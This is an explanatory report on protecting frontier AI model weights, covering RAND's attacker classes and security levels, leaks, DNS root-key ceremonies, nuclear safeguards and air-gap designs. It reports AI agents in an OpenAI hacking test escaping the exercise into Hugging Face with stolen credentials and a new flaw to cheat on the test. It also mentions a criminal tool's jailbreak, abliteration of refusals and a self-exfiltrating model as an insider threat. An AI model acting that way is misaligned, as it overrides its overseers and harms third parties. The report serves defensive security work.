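# Securing frontier model weights like critical infrastructure: air-gapping, hardware security modules and multi-party export authorisation

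## What model weights are and who might steal them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model such as GPT-4 turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the values the model uses in those calculations. Training adjusts billions of them at once until the output is useful, and they are then fixed and saved in a file. Anyone with that file, suitable chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of which numbers are multiplied together, can run the model.

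Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Their developers have always had a commercial reason to keep the weights secret. Governments have since taken an interest too, because some of these models can help with cyberattacks or weapons research, and a foreign state might want a copy.

Proposals for preventing such a copy use a few main techniques. An air gap means that a protected system has no network connection to the outside. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally without revealing them. Confidential computing runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator and its other software cannot read. It is usually combined with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which device and software are running, so that a remote party can check a machine before trusting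 it. Multi-party authorisation is a rule, enforced by the system itself, that an action needs approval from at least a set number of people. That action is often an export of weights, meaning an authorised copy or transfer out of the place that holds them (not to be confused with a legal export licence). Copying data out without permission is called exfiltration.

### What a copy is worth

The file's size depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits store each one. One trillion weights (also called parameters) at 16 bits, or two bytes, each take up 2 terabytes. Developers often round the weights, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 0.5 terabytes. A thief can also round the weights to shrink the file. Half a terabyte is a lot of data to send out of a building unnoticed, but it fits on an ordinary portable drive.

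Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and accumulated know-how. It put the cost of running a model of that generation at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is a small amount of information and hard to keep secret, and an expert may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

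The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask of it and close their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this after it found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A developer cannot monitor, cut off or recall a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals trained into its weights, but whoever holds the weights can alter them to remove those refusals, a technique known as "abliteration".

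Some developers choose to publish their weights, and there is no point in guarding those against theft. Whether to publish is a separate dispute. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that policymakers should not prohibit open weights. Open models also affect the value of stealing closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but outperforms some frontier ones on certain tasks. As that gap narrows, a stolen model keeps its advantage over free ones for less time.

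A rival could also try to steal the know-how and train its own model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so this know-how is valuable. It is also much harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a competitor may learn a valuable idea in one conversation. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone. Their size makes it reasonable to try to control every route by which they could leave, which would be hopeless for an idea, and much of the case for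 special measures around weights depends on this difference.

### RAND's attackers, attack vectors and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them, and before 2024 developers had no common way to describe this. Sella Nevo and five co-authors tried to provide one in the RAND study. They interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion): six national-security officials specialising in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They also searched the published record for real attacks.

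RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then gives each class a security level (SL) with the same number, defined as the protection that stops attackers in that class.

| Attacker class | An operation comparable to | Budget up to | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
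| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
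| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical operations, for a year, with state resources | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with access built up over decades | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

OC4 and OC5 operations differ as much in the priority a state gives them as in which state carries them out. The same intelligence service can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only occasional OC5 operations. Developers therefore have to consider how badly a given state wants their model weights, as well as which states might be interested.

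Next came the attack vectors, 38 ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing that system altogether, for instance by finding a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software
- unusual access to data or networks, including wiretaps and side channels (information leaked by a device's timing, power use or radio emissions)
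- physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
- the supply chain of software, equipment and vendors
- human intelligence, from bribery and extortion to getting an agent hired

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors and says that attackers have used the vast majority of them in practice. It includes a vector if the research found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

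The experts then estimated, for each vector and each class, how likely a single operation was to succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. The scores in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* for some of the vectors that bear on isolation, hardware and staff were these:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
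|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know of) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
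| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying scores from several rows does not give the probability that a particular laboratory will lose its model. The scores are for a hypothetical attack on an average technology company with SL1 protection, and every frontier developer would claim to be better protected than that. An attack counts as a success if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the attacker never obtains them. Each score also describes the most capable actor in its class and accounts for that actor's willingness to take the risk.

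Where a vector consists of beating a particular defence, however, the experts assumed that the defence was in place, so their estimates give some indication of how well it works. They gave an ordinary state operation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of getting digital access to an air-gapped network, and a top-priority one 60 to 80 per cent. They gave top-priority operations a somewhat lower chance, 40 to 60 per cent, of defeating tamper-resistant hardware. The experts therefore expected both defences to stop most ordinary state operations, but not to be reliable against the most determined ones. Bribery already scored 4 for OC3, so an attacker with a million dollars who faces an air gap may do better to bribe an employee.

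In the table, nine attack vectors score 1 for the three lower classes of attacker and more than 1 for a state, though the study's text counts eight. They include side channels, hardware penetration and planted job candidates. A company defending only against criminals could reasonably ignore all nine, but it would then be vulnerable to a state through each of them.

For every security level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures it considered the minimum. A measure usually enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it addresses, and RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. SL1 and SL2 consist of ordinary good practice, done thoroughly. SL3 adds multi-party authorisation and two independent security layers, meaning defences that should each hold even if every other defence has failed. SL4 requires four such layers, confidential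 computing and hardware limits on output, and SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network. RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

All of this is pooled expert judgement; nobody carried out the 38 attacks to count how many worked. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers describe the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. They held workshops where the experts could argue with one another, and they removed estimates that known cases contradicted. This makes the scores more reliable than a poll, at least for attacks with a public history.

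The experts largely agreed about amateurs, criminals and insiders, and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about states. Their answers varied especially on side channels and the possession of zero-days in bulk. Opinions on defence ranged from believing that the SL3 benchmark would keep out every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also argued heatedly over whether limits on output are a powerful defence or a useless and costly one.

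More published data would probably not have settled this. Many of the national-security interviewees told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If that is right, a count of known cases understates what states can do by an unknown amount, and outsiders have to accept the upper half of the scale largely on the word of people who cannot show their evidence. Some public evidence supports the interviewees. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. The US intelligence community also judges, in its annual threat assessment, that several foreign services can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concludes from this that the security requirements for those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out. A developer that guarded its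 weights as the average utility guards its control systems would therefore fall short of the upper levels.

### Leaks and intrusions on the public record

Two sets of valuable weights are known to have leaked. In March 2023 a copy of Llama, a model that Meta had been giving to approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked, and attributed the leak to an employee of a customer with early access. RAND treats at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of a model that was then among the best in the world. Both leaks came from outsiders to whom the developer had given the weights, not from break-ins, which is a reason to treat every authorised export as a risk in itself.

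The best-known intrusion from outside did not reach the weights. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (ITPro, 2024), which draws on the New York Times, adds that training data, algorithms and customer data are not thought to have been exposed. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public. IAPS points out that it did not notify the authorities either, because it judged the hacker to be a private individual without government backing. That judgement may well have been right, but only OpenAI was in a position to make it.

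The incidents reported in 2026 include no confirmed theft of frontier weights, although headlines have used the word "theft" loosely. It helps to distinguish stolen weights from stolen source code and from unauthorised use of a model whose weights were not taken.

Source code has leaked several times. Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. The "theft" in the title refers to Anthropic's separate complaint that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities through its answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require a copy of the weights.

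In May 2026 a group calling itself TeamPCP offered for sale what it said were Mistral's internal repositories. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mistral confirmed a breach through a contaminated software development kit but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* gives the group's unverified figures of some 450 repositories and about 5 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, so a haul of that size could not contain one. In a smaller incident of the same type at OpenAI, attackers who had compromised a popular open-source tool reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material, according to Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* (2026).

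Stolen code can save a competitor work and help an attacker find weak defences, but it does not contain the trained model. Stolen credentials may be a more serious loss because an attacker can use them to get into other systems.

Unauthorised use of a model is different from theft of its weights. In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release. Anthropic had restricted the model because it considered it capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the account to Bloomberg, whose source said that the group had kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic still held the only known copies of the weights, so it could block the group once it had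 found them. If the weights had been stolen, Anthropic could not have stopped the thieves from running the model on their own hardware.

No outsider is publicly known to have broken into a frontier developer and stolen its best model. But such a theft could stay hidden. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a state that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet. There is public evidence that weights leak through careless handling, but almost none about whether an intelligence service already has some.

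### Attackers with AI tools

RAND classifies operations by the skilled people, time and money they involve, and in 2024 the three rose together. AI systems that can do some of the skilled work weaken that link. RAND anticipated part of this change and put an asterisk beside seven attack vectors that might change very quickly, namely social engineering, password cracking and the five specific to AI. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which it scored 1 for amateurs, meaning that most of them could not do it.

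In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, a group of AI agents broke out of the exercise and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to look for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

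Nobody has reported that the agents took frontier weights. The incident also does not put every hobbyist in OC3, because one of the models was unreleased and the agents ran on a leading laboratory's resources. Public versions of closed models also refuse much of this work. Their safeguards flagged reverse engineering by Hugging Face's own investigators as an attack, so the investigators had to turn to open-weight models. Still, the agents found a new flaw, combined it with stolen passwords and moved through dozens of servers without anyone directing the break-in. A human team that did the same would have counted as professional by RAND's 2024 standard.

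Criminals with fewer resources are moving in the same direction. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that researchers at the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attack tool sent the decoy a complete set of instructions. The tool looks for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet and has them plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. It comes with around 74 tool definitions and a jailbreak, a text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. The researchers found none of the individual techniques new, but they were struck by how the tool combines them, which lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign. A decoy records what attackers attempt, not how often they succeed. This tool also targeted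 badly configured servers to mine cryptocurrency, so it is evidence about the bottom of RAND's scale rather than the top.

It also shows why a thief might want weights. These operators have to keep finding new victims because owners notice the bill and providers close accounts. Someone with a stolen frontier model would permanently have a far better planner that nobody was monitoring, which could make later thefts easier.

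RAND's scale remains more useful after this change than its examples do. An operation counts as OC3 if it is comparable to the work of ten professionals over several months, whether or not ten professionals are involved, so the classes keep their meaning as the people in them change. Attackers in the lower classes probably gain the most, because they lacked skill. A state that can already assign a thousand specialists to a target gains less new capability, though it may be able to attack many more targets. Developers with defences built for OC2 now have to expect attackers who would have counted as OC3 two years ago, and the 2024 feasibility scores are best read as lower bounds for amateurs and criminals.

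The *Threat Model* of a standard written for SL5 also treats a misaligned or compromised model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a distinct form of insider, though its current revision contains no measures specific to that case.

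## How cryptographic root keys and nuclear material are guarded

Isolated equipment, tamper-resistant hardware and approval by several people were protecting other valuable or dangerous assets long before anyone proposed them for AI weights. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, uses these measures to guard a single cryptographic key, and states use them to guard uranium and plutonium that could go into a bomb. Both systems are meant to withstand dishonest insiders as well as outside attackers, and both have had public failures during their long operation.

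### The root key of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numeric address, so someone who forges the answer can send people to the wrong machine. An extension called DNSSEC counters this with digital signatures, which the owner of a key makes with its secret half and anyone can check with its public half. The operator of each level of the name system vouches for the keys of the level below. The root zone is at the top, so no one above it can vouch for its key-signing key (KSK), and software that checks signatures must be given the public half of that key in advance. Anyone who obtained the secret half and could also tamper with network traffic could forge answers for any name that DNSSEC protects.

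The root key signs only a short list of keys. One of these belongs to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, and signs the zone's contents. The root key, which is more valuable, can therefore be kept offline in a safe for most of the year.

IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, keeps the secret key inside HSMs at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. In slides on the key ceremonies, Ondřej Filip numbers the nested security tiers, with the ceremony room as tier 4, the safe room as tier 5, the safes as tier 6 and the deposit boxes inside one of the safes as tier 7. One safe contains the HSMs, and the other contains the smartcards that activate them.

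No single person can open all the safes and deposit boxes that guard the DNS root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a "safe security controller" knows the combination to one safe and may never serve as controller of the other. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the technical community with no ties to ICANN or Verisign, and none of them may serve both sites. Each officer keeps the key to one deposit box, which also needs a guard key held by an employee called the ceremony administrator.

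### A signing ceremony, step by step

The root key comes out about four times a year, usually at alternating sites. A normal ceremony goes as follows:

1. Staff write a script of every action in advance. Verisign sends a file with the keys it wants signed for the coming quarter, and staff confirm the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) over a separate channel such as the telephone.
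2. The administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together, since neither may be there alone. They or other authorised staff escort everyone else, including the officers.
3. The safe controllers open the two safes. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.
4. At least three of the seven officers put their cards into the HSM, one at a time. They have to stay for as long as it is active.
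5. The administrator loads Verisign's file from portable media. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, or the software checks a chain of proof back to the previous quarter's file.
6. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot of the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so that consecutive ones overlap.
7. The administrator copies the signatures out and deactivates the HSM, and the equipment and cards go back into the safes.

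IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it, so the PIN adds no secrecy. The root key's protection comes from custody of the cards and from people watching one another.

Outsiders can also watch the root key ceremonies. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's operating system and its logs. Timestamps in the log filenames show four signing runs within about 16 minutes, two hours into the session. One run prepared a change of root key planned for October, and the other three covered delaying or reversing it. This openness is meant to keep a check on ICANN as well as to stop thieves. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* describes the officers as vouching to the community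 that the ceremonies are conducted properly, which makes them part of that check.

If every HSM failed, IANA could rebuild the key from encrypted backups in the equipment safes. It has split the key that decrypts these backups into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. Seven other volunteers store the shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places and prove once a year that they still have them. Anyone trying to steal the root key this way would need both a backup from a safe and five of the shares.

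### Delays, exceptions and a change of key

The best-known failure of this regime was mechanical. The day before a ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, IANA staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the ceremony as taking place on 16 February. The delay did no damage because IANA schedules each ceremony at least 33 days before anyone needs the new signatures.

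Two months later the pandemic kept the independent officers at home. They gave their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff beforehand and took part remotely, so they no longer had physical control of the cards. IANA also amended its policy on 7 April 2020 to allow signatures further in advance. On 23 April it signed for three quarters at once rather than one, and it did the same in February 2021. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) also provides for drilling the officers' boxes open on camera if they cannot attend. A rule that requires three outsiders to be present needs an exception for when they cannot come, and an attacker may find that exception easier to exploit.

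IANA can also replace the root key. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a key generated in 2024 took over signing on 11 October 2026 from one used since 2018. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change went as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. The old key remains trusted until IANA revokes it, which is planned for 11 January 2027. IANA then plans to remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

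IANA published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it, so that the servers that check signatures could learn to trust it. ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of the servers that send back data trusted the key before the deadline. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that an earlier replacement key, generated in 2023, never went into service because the HSMs that held it were reaching the end of their support.

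IANA would have to move faster after a theft. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) commits it to publishing an interim key within 48 hours, but operators must get at least 30 days' notice before the new key takes over. Any server that misses the update stops working. A stolen root key would eventually become useless to the thief, but perhaps not for a month or more.

### Weapons-usable nuclear material

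Nuclear security starts by grading the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its physical protection recommendations known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5 (2011), sorts it by how much someone would need for a bomb and how much further work it would take. For material that has not been in a reactor, the main thresholds are:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
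| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a formula for mixed holdings, so that a site cannot avoid the top category by holding a little of each material. The formula adds the grams of uranium-235 (enriched to at least 20 per cent) to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and the strictest rules apply from a total of 5,000. A site with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium has a total of 5,500, so it falls under those rules even though neither amount would reach the threshold alone.

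Category I nuclear material should be kept in an inner area, inside a protected area with a fence, intrusion sensors and guards. Guards search people and vehicles both entering and leaving. Barriers such as fences and vault doors are there mainly to delay an intruder. The design works if the delay that remains after the first alarm is longer than the guards need to arrive, so barriers that nobody is watching do little.

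The IAEA recommends constant surveillance inside the inner area, which a site can provide through the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present, each with enough knowledge of the work to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule grew out of American concern about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, which decades later drew up the security levels for AI weights, studied how a weapon might go off by accident or through one person's unauthorised act. They recommended, among other measures, requiring at least two people to arm a weapon and fitting weapons with coded locks.

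In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Visitors from Congress had found some of these weapons on allied aircraft with a single American sentry beside them. A permissive action link keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief cannot simply set off a stolen weapon, although the fissile material inside is still worth stealing. The code also has to be secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the launch codes of Minuteman missiles, a separate safeguard, had been set to eight zeros until 1977. The US Air Force denies this.

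### Counting the stock

Fences and pairs of workers may still miss a patient insider, so nuclear sites also keep accounts. At regular intervals the operator measures everything on site and compares it with the books:

**unaccounted difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock**

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40, ships 35 and then finds 104 has 1 kilogram unaccounted for. That could be theft, material stuck in the pipes or a measurement error. In large plants, small measurement errors can add up to more than a bomb's worth of material, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 70 kilograms. To keep false alarms down to 5 per cent, it must ignore any difference below about 115 kilograms, or 1.65 standard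 errors. A real loss must then reach about 230 kilograms to have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm. Inspectors therefore want more frequent balances, and they add cameras and seals.

The British reprocessing plant THORP, at Sellafield, shows how long nuclear material accounts can take to reveal a loss. A broken pipe there leaked about 83 cubic metres of liquid, containing some 160 kilograms of plutonium, onto the floor of a sealed cell. The leak may have begun in the summer of 2004, and staff did not find it until April 2005, when a discrepancy in the accounts led them to check with a camera. Nobody had stolen anything, but a thief would have had months before anyone noticed the loss.

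Small thefts can also go undetected within the measurement error. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a worker at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small portions over several months. The plant's accounts allowed for a certain loss in processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. Police caught him by chance when he was with neighbours they were arresting on suspicion of another theft.

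Physical barriers have failed more visibly. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and struck it with hammers, but did not get inside. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that sensors had detected them, but that guards were used to false alarms and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. Y-12 had bought the right equipment, but its upkeep and the guards' response failed, and neither failure would be visible from a list of installed measures.

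Checks by several people can also fail together. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have inspected the missiles in turn, but each either skipped the check or relied on someone else's. It took about 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing.

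### How far the comparison with weights holds

Several writers on AI have drawn on these regimes. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) cites vaults that need two people with two keys, and recommends that developers put two-party control on the systems they use to build frontier models. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares AI secrets with nuclear ones in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He calls for isolated data centres with military-grade physical security and approval by several people before any code runs, and he thinks companies could not achieve this without the government. Whether it makes sense to apply these controls to model weights depends on how similar weights are to root keys and nuclear material.

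| | Root key | Weapons-usable material | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few hundred bytes | Kilograms | Roughly 0.5 to 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters |
| Use | Minutes, about four times a year | Long storage, with some processing | Continuous, on many machines |
| Does theft leave a gap in the stock? | Only if the thief takes the hardware | Yes, within measurement error | Only if the thief takes the hardware |
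| Can the owner cancel what was stolen? | Yes, over weeks | No, though a coded lock may disable a stolen weapon | No |
| People involved | 21 volunteers and a small staff, none of whom sees the key | Vetted staff, working in pairs | Engineers and researchers who need the model to work |

Of the nuclear safeguards, material accounting is the least applicable to model weights. It works because stolen material is missing from the vault, whereas someone who copies weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The theft of a bomb design is a closer parallel. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945. No inventory could have revealed this, and the authorities identified him only in 1949, when codebreakers read old Soviet cables. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr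 Wang, makes a similar distinction. It compares advanced chips to fissile material, which governments can track, and treats weights as sensitive information that developers must keep secret. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also focuses on hardware. It concludes that, with enough preparation, states could verify limits on AI about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements. Such checks would not show whether someone had copied a model.

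Some nuclear accounting practices are still useful for protecting weights. A register of every authorised copy would help a developer find forgotten copies on poorly guarded machines, which RAND lists among the routes of attack. A count of drives would reveal a missing drive. To catch copying over a network, though, the developer has to monitor outgoing data, much as nuclear guards search people leaving. The large size of the weights makes this easier, whereas a 2,048-bit root key would fit in a single short message or on a slip of paper. A thief could still use Smirnov's method and send the file in small pieces over a long period.

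A theft of weights is also harder to remedy than a theft of the root key. A stolen root key is useful only while other people's computers trust it, so IANA can make it worthless, but stolen weights run whether or not anyone trusts them. The nearest equivalent to a permissive action link is encryption, since a thief who copies an encrypted file without its key cannot use it. However, a model has to be decrypted whenever it is running, while a weapon can stay locked for its whole life. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) makes the related point that weights must be online to serve customers, which makes them a target.

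The same constant use rules out a ceremony for ordinary operation, because a server reads the weights from memory for every piece of text it produces and three officers cannot insert smartcards each time. A ceremony is still possible for rarer events, such as copying weights to a new data centre or changing who has access. The closest equivalent to IANA's root key is the master key that protects the encryption of stored weights. It is tiny, people seldom need to handle it in person, and the developer can replace it. A developer could guard it almost exactly as IANA guards the root key, although replacing it would do nothing about a copy of the weights that someone had already decrypted.

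AI developers would find it harder to limit access to so few people. IANA can rely on a few dozen because the root key's one task never changes and nobody needs to see the key to do it. Researchers improving a model want to inspect and modify its weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about how far a company could cut access. Developers also have less time to recover from a failure than IANA, which had weeks of valid signatures left when its safe jammed. A company that needs three people's approval to restore a failed service at night will be under pressure to allow an emergency override, which it would have to guard as carefully as the weights.

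## Isolating the weights from outside networks

An outsider trying to copy a model's weights would usually do so over a network, and an air gap removes that route. But unlike the DNS root key, weights are in constant use, and anyone using them has to send data in and get data out.

How much has to cross the gap depends on the work. A training job runs for weeks or months and takes in terabytes of text, but needs little outside contact once the data is loaded. A research experiment is smaller but needs fewer restrictions, since a researcher may want to read individual weights, alter them or run code written that morning. A user's query is only a few hundred words, but it can come from anywhere and the user expects an answer within seconds. Three designs published between 2024 and 2026 use isolation to protect the weights, and they differ mainly in which of these kinds of work they give up.

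### RAND's isolated network

In its 2024 study, RAND calls for stricter isolation at higher security levels (SLs). At SL3, isolation is one of three options. Engineers may run any code on the weights, with unlimited output, on a computer or network with no outside connection, provided that USB ports and Bluetooth are off and no storage device enters or leaves the room. The other two options keep the connection but restrict either the software that touches the weights or the amount it can output. SL4 isolates the stored weights and requires specialised hardware for every outside interface. At SL5, weights that are not in production use sit on a completely isolated network. Nobody has unsupervised access, and data transfer rules must stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

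Training fits an isolated network fairly well, because staff can bring the data in on drives and the run then needs no outside connection until it ends. Repairs are harder. RAND wants security to take priority over availability, so that staff may not connect an outside device to the network even to debug a critical fault. An attacker may have caused the fault in the hope that people in a hurry would open a connection.

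Researchers working inside an isolated room keep most of their freedom. Popular software for debugging a model, or for interpretability research (the study of its internal calculations), has full access to the weights, and RAND notes that such workflows don't currently meet any of its three options. They would be acceptable in an isolated room. RAND calls the isolated room promising for the most flexible work, but says it costs more and is harder to scale.

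Isolation also depends on searching people at the door. RAND reasons that people can carry out only a little data in their heads or on paper, but warns that it may become harder to ensure nobody is carrying a digital device. Memory cards the size of a fingernail already hold a terabyte, twice what a trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits per weight.

RAND exempts production use from the isolation, so the copy that answers customers' queries stays connected. Yet RAND also believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it recommended developing a device like an HSM that could run models. A developer following the benchmark would keep its research copies behind an air gap but have the same weights on servers that customers can reach, and an attacker would target those servers. The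 isolation fully protects a model only until its release, or for as long as the developer does not sell access to it.

### The SL5 standard's network and weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier laboratories, published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft avoids the production problem by specifying a network with no publicly accessible part. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research, where they expect a model to earn more through internal research than through sales to customers.

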